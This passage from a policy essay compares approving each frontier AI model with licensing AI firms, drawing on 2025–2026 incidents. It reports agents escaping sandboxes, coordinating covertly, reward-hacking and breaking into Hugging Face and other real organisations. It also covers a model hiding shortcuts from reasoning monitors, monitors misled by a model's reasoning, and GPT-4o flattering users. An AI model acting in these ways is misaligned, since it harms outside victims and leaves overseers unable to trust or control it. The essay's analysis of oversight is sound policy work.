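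The best evidence of actual lapses comes from developers' own disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were missing from its contractors' exchanges with its models, about 400,000 a day, for eleven months. The filters are separate from the weights, so no test of the model alone would have revealed the problem. Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, reports that Anthropic fixed a lapse in its biological safeguards and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

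This supports the second step of the argument, because the risk depended on whether the firm kept its safeguards running. It does not establish why the filters were off. Competition may have left too few people to check them, or someone may have made a mistake that could happen at any large company. To tell which, researchers would need to compare lapses across many firms, or within one firm under more and less competitive pressure. Comparing firms is difficult because only a few work at the frontier, and they do not all report lapses in the same way.

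A firm that reports its lapses can look worse than one that hides them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by Anthropic's disclosures, on the assumption that the company had not left out the worst. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, and had not expected the company to reveal them all.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law that applied only to firms whose models had shown dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. This matters because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the newest models.

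### Measuring a firm's conduct

Critics can reply that safety culture and competent management are vague and much harder to measure than a model's performance on a test, which gives a score that others can check. A firm can also fake both by writing impressive policies and coaching its staff before an inspection. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that very specific rules can encourage firms to tick boxes instead of making themselves safer.

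The best reply is to measure what the firm does. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions that have fairly definite answers:

- How long do internal agents usually work without a person directing them?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
- How many employees can use the internal models, and how senior are they?
- Has the firm tried to make a model fool its monitoring systems?

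Auditors can check some of the answers against the company's records. They can also attack the safeguards directly, as Rein did, and a firm can't pass that kind of test just by having a well-written policy.

Numbers about a firm can still mislead. A company might truthfully report that people review 95 per cent of the changes its agents make, even if each review takes only ten seconds. An auditor could test the reviews by slipping harmless but obvious errors into the code and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only 30 of 100, review would be a weak safeguard even though it covered 95 per cent of changes.

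Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found employees tend to do better work when they anticipate an audit. This is a problem if the auditor makes a single announced visit and sees only the firm at its best. Frequent or surprise checks make the effect useful, because staff have to expect an audit at any time.

Tests of models are also less reliable than the objection assumes. Scores depend heavily on scaffolding, a model may hide what it can do, and some tests become too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

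A survey of 16 employees is weak evidence. If one in ten employees thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 per cent of the time (0.9^16). The staff are also judging their own employer's product. To decide how far to trust the result, a regulator would have to ask about the company, specifically how it chose the 16 people and whether they felt free to disagree.

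Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules for it. They recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. This approach would suit the view that the danger lies in the organization, but it needs regulators who understand the work, and Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information. For now, outsiders given access to a firm can measure its access controls, monitoring and security reasonably well, but they have no comparable way to measure whether its executives would stop a profitable project in an emergency.

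### Weak firms, small firms and escaped weights

A second objection is that a careless firm can do no frontier harm without a capable model. This is nearly true, though such a firm could still lose a valuable secret. Carelessness mostly multiplies a danger that comes from capability, as in the invented table of careful and careless firms.

The objection does show that a regulator needs a way to identify the firms whose carelessness matters, either by what their models can do or by something that tends to accompany those capabilities, such as heavy spending on AI research. But it does not follow that regulators should examine only models. Every frontier developer has capable models or is about to train one, so differences in conduct among these firms can matter a great deal.

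Another worry is that compliance would burden small firms more than large ones, which can more easily afford audits, security staff and reports. If compliance cost every firm $20 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high spending threshold, such as $1 billion a year, would exempt small firms. Ball adds that a fixed threshold for models eventually covers smaller companies too, as they come to train models that exceed it.

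A large developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, in areas such as banking and employment law. They also argue that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

Their reply works better for the smallest firms than for those just above the threshold. If officials judge conduct by comparing it with what the largest developers do, a newcomer with a different but equally safe way of working may struggle to satisfy them. Broad principles would allow more variety but leave firms less certain about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty, which is more plausible for a company with a large legal department. The exemption might also miss a small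 firm that uses distillation or a stolen method to build a dangerous model while spending well below the threshold.

The organization view is weakest on harm by people who already have the model's weights. The best reply is that the developer's conduct still determines whether a dangerous model gets out and how long defenders have to prepare. But once other people hold copies, even perfect knowledge of how the firm is managed would not make those copies safer.

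Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept this. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for large developers may not be enough, but would still be necessary because new dangers would continue to appear first at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for the older models. Strict limits on who may possess or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about investing massively in protecting critical infrastructure, which would probably rely on frontier models for defence.

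## Incidents that test the two views

On the artifact view, failures should occur with particular weights, whoever runs them, whereas on the organization view, they should depend on a firm's decisions, and changing the model within the same firm should make less difference. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence for comparing the two views. They also show whether an authority that approves releases, or one that licenses firms, would have had a chance to intervene.

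### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, stolen credentials and reached some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know which model the attacker had used. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

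The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. Many copies of the models worked on it as separate agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents found ways around the isolation and left messages for one another on a shared internal service. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's statement.

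| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI closes some of the agents' routes and resumes its hacking tests |
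| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to steal the test's solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, disagreed. They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's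 version of the scoring did not check how a model had obtained its answer.

The weights contributed both the skill and the habits behind the attack. A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. A training run that contributed to the research model rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test environment, and these attempts became more common over time. The agents also rarely gave up. They discussed 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. But some agents read the board, wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. Since only two models were involved, copies of the same weights probably behaved differently.

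OpenAI's decisions mattered at least as much. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is close to a substitution test, since it puts the same weights in a different setting. However, OpenAI designed the test with hindsight, and a hundredfold reduction can leave a lot of risk. If one run in 20 would otherwise lead to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would lower that to one in 2,000, and a company that carries out 10,000 runs should still expect five attacks.

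A developer can also monitor a model while measuring it at full strength. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had also seen warning signs in late May and, according to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June, when they let the run continue.

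A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered this incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model. An approving authority would also want to know how well a model can hack with its safeguards off, which is what OpenAI was trying to find out. A rule requiring approval before internal use would have applied earlier, but the authority would have had to find out how the model tended to behave without running a similar test itself.

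A firm licence could have required OpenAI to monitor such tests and to say in advance who must stop a run. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for the most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have helped on 27 June only if someone had classed the alert as severe, and the staff on duty evidently did not think it was.

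### Several models and one open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found Claude models breaking into the systems of three real organizations. The tests came from Irregular, a company that checks models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

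In one scenario, Irregular had also given the models a fictional target company whose name matched a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to a human oversight. The same contractor's tests also led models from OpenAI and Meta to compromise outside organizations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

The weights made a visible difference here, since several models met the same kind of error and responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued. Claude Mythos 5, while asserting in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it from there. An internal research model eventually concluded that its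 target was real and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most cases when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a true simulation and tested different models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The developer and the setting were the same, so the difference came from the models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so they might do better or worse on the real internet.

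The two companies left the connection open without noticing and did not monitor the tests live. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had studied the records more closely and withdrawn that judgement. It thought the models had misread evidence in ways that seemed to justify continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly.

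Irregular argues that the mix-up over the company name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. That is a fair point about ability, but Anthropic's simulation measured willingness, which varied a great deal among its models.

An authority that approved models for release would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic says it found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its own audits before release. The misbehaviour was also rare, as the three incidents in the July disclosure involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, an authority that made 1,000 runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one break-in.

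A licence held by Anthropic would have applied to Irregular only indirectly, through conditions on how Anthropic chooses and checks its contractors. Anthropic has now set such requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking. An authority could also license the testers, which might be more efficient when one contractor's mistake affects three developers.

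Government testers can make similar mistakes. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise in which it deliberately gave models internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported that Mythos 5 invented online identities and sent phishing emails to real software developers. The institute detected the activity three days after the exercise began and contained it within about an hour. Approving models one by one would require many more tests like this, and somebody would have to contain them.

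### Google's misplaced penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get credit for a task without doing it properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone relying on the written reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed the unmentioned ones.

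Training had put this habit in the weights, so a second company that received a copy would have had a model that took shortcuts without mentioning them. The company could not have told from the files that a penalty had been misapplied. The damage would have been hard to notice because the model's reasoning would have looked better than before.

Google caused the problem through an error in its training setup and used its records to work out what had happened. Dragan and Popa use the episode to explain why Google does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Every developer chooses whether to do so during training, and the choice affects how much the developer can learn about the model later.

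A model's written reasoning can mislead outsiders even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because it may contain honest mistakes or habitually leave things out. OpenAI's plan to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face relies heavily on monitoring what models write. But when Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the records of its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the model's environment was simulated.

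An authority considering this model for release might have taken the 61 per cent fall as an improvement. It would have needed tests that checked the model's actions separately from its explanations to find the hidden shortcuts. Checks for sandbagging could face the same difficulty, because a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning could give an evaluator false confidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a sandbagging check in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

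A licence for the company could have required Google to keep records of training errors and report the serious ones. An inspector could then have asked whether Google had discarded the affected weights or used them to build something else. The reporting requirement would work only if Google noticed the error. A developer that applied the same penalty on purpose, believing it was good practice, would have had nothing to report.

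### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the effect, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

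This is the clearest example of a fault in the weights among the six cases. The company, the product and the users stayed the same, and restoring the old weights removed the behaviour, while the new instructions only reduced it. If OpenAI had published the updated weights, people could have kept running the flattering version after the company withdrew it.

The fault came from how OpenAI trained the model. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

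OpenAI also had a warning before release, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later said this had been the wrong decision.

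Approval of GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 would not have covered the flattery problem, which did not yet exist. OpenAI had since made several major updates to the model without changing its name. If each update had needed fresh approval, an official would have had to reject this one because a few testers had a bad feeling about it, despite seeing the same good scores as OpenAI. An authority could now add a test for flattery, but it probably would not have thought of one before the problem appeared.

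A firm licence could have set conditions on how OpenAI made the decision, such as requiring a senior employee to answer testers' concerns in writing before a release. That would have forced someone to take the warning seriously, though that person might still have trusted the numbers. Most proposals for frontier AI rules aim to prevent mass casualties and large-scale damage, and the flattery was a different kind of harm. Officials concerned with disasters might not have acted on it under either system.

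### Grok's changed instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it answers users publicly on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer's software adds to each conversation. Three changes to the instructions or the software around Grok caused trouble in 2025:

- In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval.
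- On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions and had got round its review process.
- In July, Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the software and instructions around the model, which had been active for 16 hours.

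With the weights it had, the model would follow such instructions and could write such remarks. Firmer training might have made it refuse, but measuring how much the training mattered would require testing the same instructions on other companies' models. The weights cannot explain the timing, because the behaviour started and stopped as xAI changed the text and code around the model. In July the company said that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model, so someone who had stolen the weights the day before would not have received it.

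The organization's part is much larger in the Grok incidents than in the GPT-4o case. In May, one person could change what Grok told its users without a colleague checking the edit. xAI promised to prevent unreviewed edits, publish Grok's instructions and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. The July episode came less than two months later. xAI did not describe that change as unauthorised, so a rule against unreviewed edits might not have stopped it.

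An authority that approved only Grok's weights would have had nothing new to examine. If it had also approved the instructions, xAI would have needed permission for every edit, including the ones that removed the offending lines. xAI chose instead to publish the instructions, which takes little effort and lets outsiders notice a change quickly.

If the authority had licensed the company, it could have required a second person to approve each edit and checked the company's records for breaches. It could also have treated three failures in about five months as a sign of poor management, even though each was small and brief. An authority that assessed models one at a time would have had little reason to connect them.

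### Attackers with open models and resold accounts

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though the centre did not consider them novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

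Attackers who ran open models got what they needed from the weights, and better management at the developer could no longer have made a difference. Weaker weights would have made the attacks slower and more expensive but would not have ended them, since people had used the same methods before. The freedom that open models give these attackers can also help their targets. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

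The developer of an open model contributed only the decision to publish the weights. Resold access is different because the model still runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Whoever runs it can look for accounts that behave like attackers and close them. In these cases a company could have supervised the model's use but did not know who its real customer was. The victims' organizations also contributed by leaving known weaknesses unrepaired.

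Release approval suits this case better than any of the others. An authority could have refused to let a developer publish the weights of a model that was good at hacking, and no later action would have had the same effect. But the authority would need power over the developer, and many of the leading open-weight models come from China, outside the jurisdiction of British or American regulators. It would also have to predict which models attackers would find useful, which is hard because a cheap, fairly ordinary model may be enough for an attack that uses no new methods.

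A firm licence could have required developers to check who their customers are and to look for resold accounts. It could also have restricted the release of weights, in which case it would have worked much like an approval.

### Which incidents become public

Five of the six cases rest mainly on what developers disclosed about themselves, so failures inside firms are probably overrepresented. Developers keep logs of what their models do and can search them later. The first two victims Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins and might never have noticed if the company had not told them. People who attack others with a downloaded model have no reason to publish their logs.

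For five days, the public knew only that an unidentified AI system had attacked Hugging Face. The company thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into helping or used an unrestricted open-weight model. The attack became known as a failure inside OpenAI because OpenAI found the evidence in its own systems. If a stranger had carried out the same attack with downloaded weights, no developer would have had that evidence, and the model might have remained unidentified.

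A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 incidents happen at developers in a year and another 100 involve outsiders with copies of a model. If developers trace and disclose 30 of their own incidents, while investigators identify the model in only five of the others, the public record will contain six times as many incidents at developers as among outsiders, even though the two kinds are equally common.

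Developers also decide how much to disclose. A week after the first reports about Irregular, Martin asked the company whether any other clients had had the same problem, and it declined to say. Outside investigators also depend on what developers let them see. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined events from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the days after the break-in when OpenAI had not yet noticed it, both of which matter for judging the firm.

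METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access would help explain each incident, but it would not show how often such incidents occur, because nobody knows how many went unrecorded or how many times agents behaved properly in similar conditions.

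A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. The attack on Hugging Face shows that a model can do harm before its release, and Anthropic's simulation shows that capable models can behave differently in the same careless setting. The six cases were picked for their variety, so they cannot establish which kind of failure is most common. None of them caused deaths on a large scale, so they are also weak evidence about where the worst risks lie.

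For a fairer comparison, researchers could start with the victims, taking a random sample of computer break-ins and finding out how many involved a downloaded model, a commercial account or a developer's own agents. This would be difficult even with good records. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and still could not tell which model was behind it.

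## Which view supports per-model approval and which supports firm licensing

The view that the danger lies in the model does not automatically support approving each model, nor does the view that it lies in the firm automatically support licensing firms. Dynamite is dangerous whoever holds it, yet the US government controls it largely by licensing the businesses that make, import and sell it. Harmful bacteria in milk often come from the way a dairy operates, yet inspectors look for them by testing the milk.

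Someone who accepts the artifact view could favour firm licences, because a firm's security largely determines whether dangerous weights are leaked or stolen. Per-model approval could appeal to someone who accepts the organization view, because needing approval gives a firm a reason to let officials see how it operates.

### What per-model approval requires

The case for per-model approval needs three further premises:

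1. The hazard is already in the model when the authority makes its decision.
2. The authority can measure the hazard at that time.
3. What people do afterwards changes it little.

A child's car seat comes close to meeting all three conditions. The seat in the crash test has the same shell and straps as the ones sold in shops, the test measures how well it protects a dummy, and parents rarely rebuild the seat.

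The hazard from a frontier model may appear too late or too early for an approval decision to catch it. GPT-4o's flattery came with an update almost a year after launch, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company had any plan to release the main model involved. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a model that gains abilities from something its developer doesn't have. For example, a government might connect a model to a secret list of software flaws, and neither the developer nor an ordinary regulator could test what the model could then do.

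Hazards are difficult to measure even when they are present. Korzekwa recounts an experiment with simulated organisms that copied themselves. The researcher, Charles Ofria, wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he paused the simulation at each mutation and measured the mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying themselves there. These were very simple programs with no understanding of what a test was, and a frontier model has many more ways to tell that someone is testing it.

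Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that evaluators ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, a more modest aim than finding the most the model could ever do. An authority might conclude, for example, that a group with $1 million and three months could not use a certain model to shut down a power station. Testers can answer this kind of question, but the answer goes out of date as scaffolding improves and computing power gets cheaper, so an approval based on it would need an expiry date.

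A developer's later choices also matter a great deal for a hosted model. xAI changed Grok's behaviour by editing its system prompt, and fine-tuning is cheap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, its later choices have almost no effect on existing copies. The decision to publish is the last one an authority can review, so approval is much more useful for published models than for hosted ones. Officials would still have to predict how far other people could improve the model.

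Approval also delays release. Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that a laboratory has only a few months after release before competitors catch up and its profit margins shrink, so each week of delay uses up part of that period. Ball has an interest in the question because by July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Still, the short lag between closed and open models makes his point plausible. If a developer has four months to earn most of a model's profit, a six-week review uses up more than a third of that time.

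The authority's workload could be large too. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, or about 57 new models a year. If six people took three months to review each model, the authority would need about 85 reviewers. If each model also had five updates that required a full review, it would need more than 500. The authority would need fewer reviewers if it raised the threshold or reviewed minor updates quickly, but quick reviews would require it to decide which updates were minor.

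### What a firm licence requires

Firm licensing rests on a different set of premises:

1. The firm's conduct largely determines the risk.
2. Inspectors can find out what that conduct is.
3. The risk stays with a firm that the authority can identify and reach.

OpenAI's conduct clearly mattered in the attack on Hugging Face, because its normal software and instructions would have made the attack much less likely. A developer's conduct matters much less when a criminal runs a downloaded model. Outsiders can check a firm's monitoring more easily than its executives' resolve. Goemans and colleagues also warn that rules for organizations can be reduced to completing paperwork, and that licences may protect established firms from new competitors.

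The risk spreads beyond the firm once someone steals the weights or the firm publishes them. It can also start with an outside contractor such as Irregular. A developer's licence gives officials only indirect influence over such contractors.

A licence is useful only if the firm believes that the authority might withdraw it. Withdrawing the licence of a developer with hundreds of millions of users would cut off hospitals, businesses and government offices that had done nothing wrong, so officials would be reluctant to do it, and the developer would know that.

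Bank regulators can impose penalties short of revoking a license. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, a limit it kept in place until 2025. An AI regulator could similarly forbid a developer from running more agents inside the company until it had fixed its monitoring. This would penalize the firm without interrupting service to its customers.

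### Four combinations of trigger and duty

A law can be triggered by facts about a model or about a firm, and the duty it imposes can also concern either one. The next table applies this distinction to a hypothetical developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations, along with several smaller models.

| | Duty about models | Duty about conduct |
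|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: a model above 10^26 operations** | The developer must have its largest model tested for hacking ability before release | The developer must protect all its research secrets, including those it has not yet used in a model |
| **Trigger: research spending above $1 billion a year** | The developer must report twice a year on dangerous abilities found in any of its models | The developer must give a named person the power to stop any test, at any hour |

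The rule about testing the largest model is closest to per-model approval. It would become approval if the developer also had to wait for an official's permission. It does not cover the smaller models, even if one of them is better at hacking, or anything the developer does with the large model before release.

The twice-yearly report also covers models, but a developer must file it because of how much the developer spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour such reports because nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The developer would report on everything it was training, storing or supplying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or add substantially to the risk of severe harm, whether that meant a new model, a change to an old one or a new training method. People could still disagree about what counts as major,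 but they would be disagreeing about danger, which officials want to know about, rather than about where one model ends and the next begins.

Training one large model triggers the duty to protect research secrets, but the duty covers the whole firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this as a mixed option. In their example, a law could impose duties on any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations or at least $100 million of computing power. They think this could be a sensible step towards a trigger based fully on the firm.

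The mixed option makes some of the problems with counting compute less important. A rule that applies model by model gives a developer a reason to keep each model just below the threshold. Under the mixed rule, one model clearly above the threshold is enough to cover the whole company, so disputes about its other models no longer affect coverage. The option does not help with a developer whose models are all just below the threshold.

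The duty to give someone the power to stop a test concerns only the firm, both in what triggers it and in what it requires. It would have been relevant at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when staff received an alert and let the run continue. It would have applied even if the model being tested had been too small to meet any compute threshold.

A law's trigger determines which developers it covers, and its duties determine which of their actions it covers, so a legislature can fix one without changing the other. Officials who worry about secret internal use at large laboratories need duties about conduct, while those who worry about a small company with a dangerous model need a trigger that covers small companies.

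### A trigger of one billion dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law sets a $1 billion threshold for what a firm spent on AI research last year or plans to spend this year, but the threshold is only an illustration. They suggest that a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine a spending test with a test about models.

Such a trigger has practical advantages. Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking when and how easily a trigger can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. A firm can estimate its research budget and training compute before training begins, but it learns a model's test scores only after training and the number of users only after release. If a developer discovers at release that the law applies to it, it is too late to follow a rule about how to choose training data.

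The word "plans" is a problem because only the firm knows its plans. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few reported anything. A regulator would need the power to see budgets, although for most firms it could rely on last year's accounts.

Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of triggers based on general facts about a company. Such a trigger could miss a small firm with an influential model, as they believe DeepSeek showed, and cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. A trigger based only on spending on general-purpose AI research could still miss the small firm, but it avoids the second problem, since a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would normally spend very little on that research.

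In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that compute is the better trigger for now. They concede that giving a model more time to think improves its results. But among models given the same thinking time, those with more training compute tend to do better. They also consider training compute hard to disguise. They would use it as a first filter before testing capabilities, with lighter duties or exemptions for firms that pose less risk.

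Arnold and Bernardo's argument is good for models trained from scratch but weaker for distilled ones, which can gain much of a larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. They acknowledge this and suggest that rules against particular dangers may have to cover distilled models too.

#### Splitting a company to avoid the rule

A spending threshold gives a large developer a reason to split up. A company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research could divide itself into five that spend $400 million each, none of which would reach the threshold.

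Officials could respond with a rule like the common-control test in banking, one of the existing rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan point to. Under that test, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 per cent of any class of the bank's voting shares, if it controls the election of most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence over how the bank is run. Under a similar rule, officials would add up the five companies' spending and treat them as one developer with a budget of $2 billion. Courts can also look behind a company to its owners, or combine the assets of related companies in a bankruptcy.

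Common ownership is easier to handle than other arrangements. A developer could pay an independent contractor to generate training data, or buy discounted computing power from a cloud company that owns 10 per cent of the developer. The law would have to say whether the contractor's research counts as the developer's, and whether to value the computing power at the price the developer paid or the market price. If a developer pays $600 million for computing power worth $1.2 billion, the choice of price determines whether that purchase alone takes it over the threshold.

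Developers can avoid a compute threshold as well. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using an unusually large amount of computing power to answer each question. None of these requires a false company structure. The risk of evasion is therefore a reason to draft a spending rule carefully, but it does not favour a compute trigger.

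A small firm that never intended to avoid the law is harder to cover. If it spends $80 million and produces a dangerous model by distillation, officials have no hidden parent company to find. A law could cover firms that meet either a spending threshold or a capability threshold, but regulators would again have to measure capabilities, which is difficult, and firms would again have a reason not to look for dangerous ones.

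Any of these triggers will also need revision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the choice of threshold does not greatly affect how audits should work, as long as officials can change it when it stops identifying the right developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer changes than a compute trigger, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The projected rise from 30 to 200 models above 10^26 operations supports their view. But a spending threshold can also become outdated if frontier research becomes much more expensive and companies well behind the frontier start spending $1 billion a year.

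### How regulators treat drugs, aircraft, reactors and banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. They contrast this with medicines, where rules apply first to each drug. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a company can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. The contrast is useful, but regulators in banking, medicine, aviation and nuclear power all use more than one kind of control.

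#### Drugs and the factories that make them

The US Food and Drug Administration approves each new drug separately, using evidence from trials of that drug. It also inspects factories, often before approving a drug to be made there, and enforces rules on cleanliness, testing and record-keeping. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if the manufacturer broke these rules, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the drug itself.

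Approving a drug's formula does not guarantee that every batch is safe. In 2007 and 2008, a contaminant entered supplies of heparin, a blood thinner that doctors had used for decades, and American officials linked the contaminated drug to dozens of deaths. The approved formula was as safe as before, but some vials did not match it.

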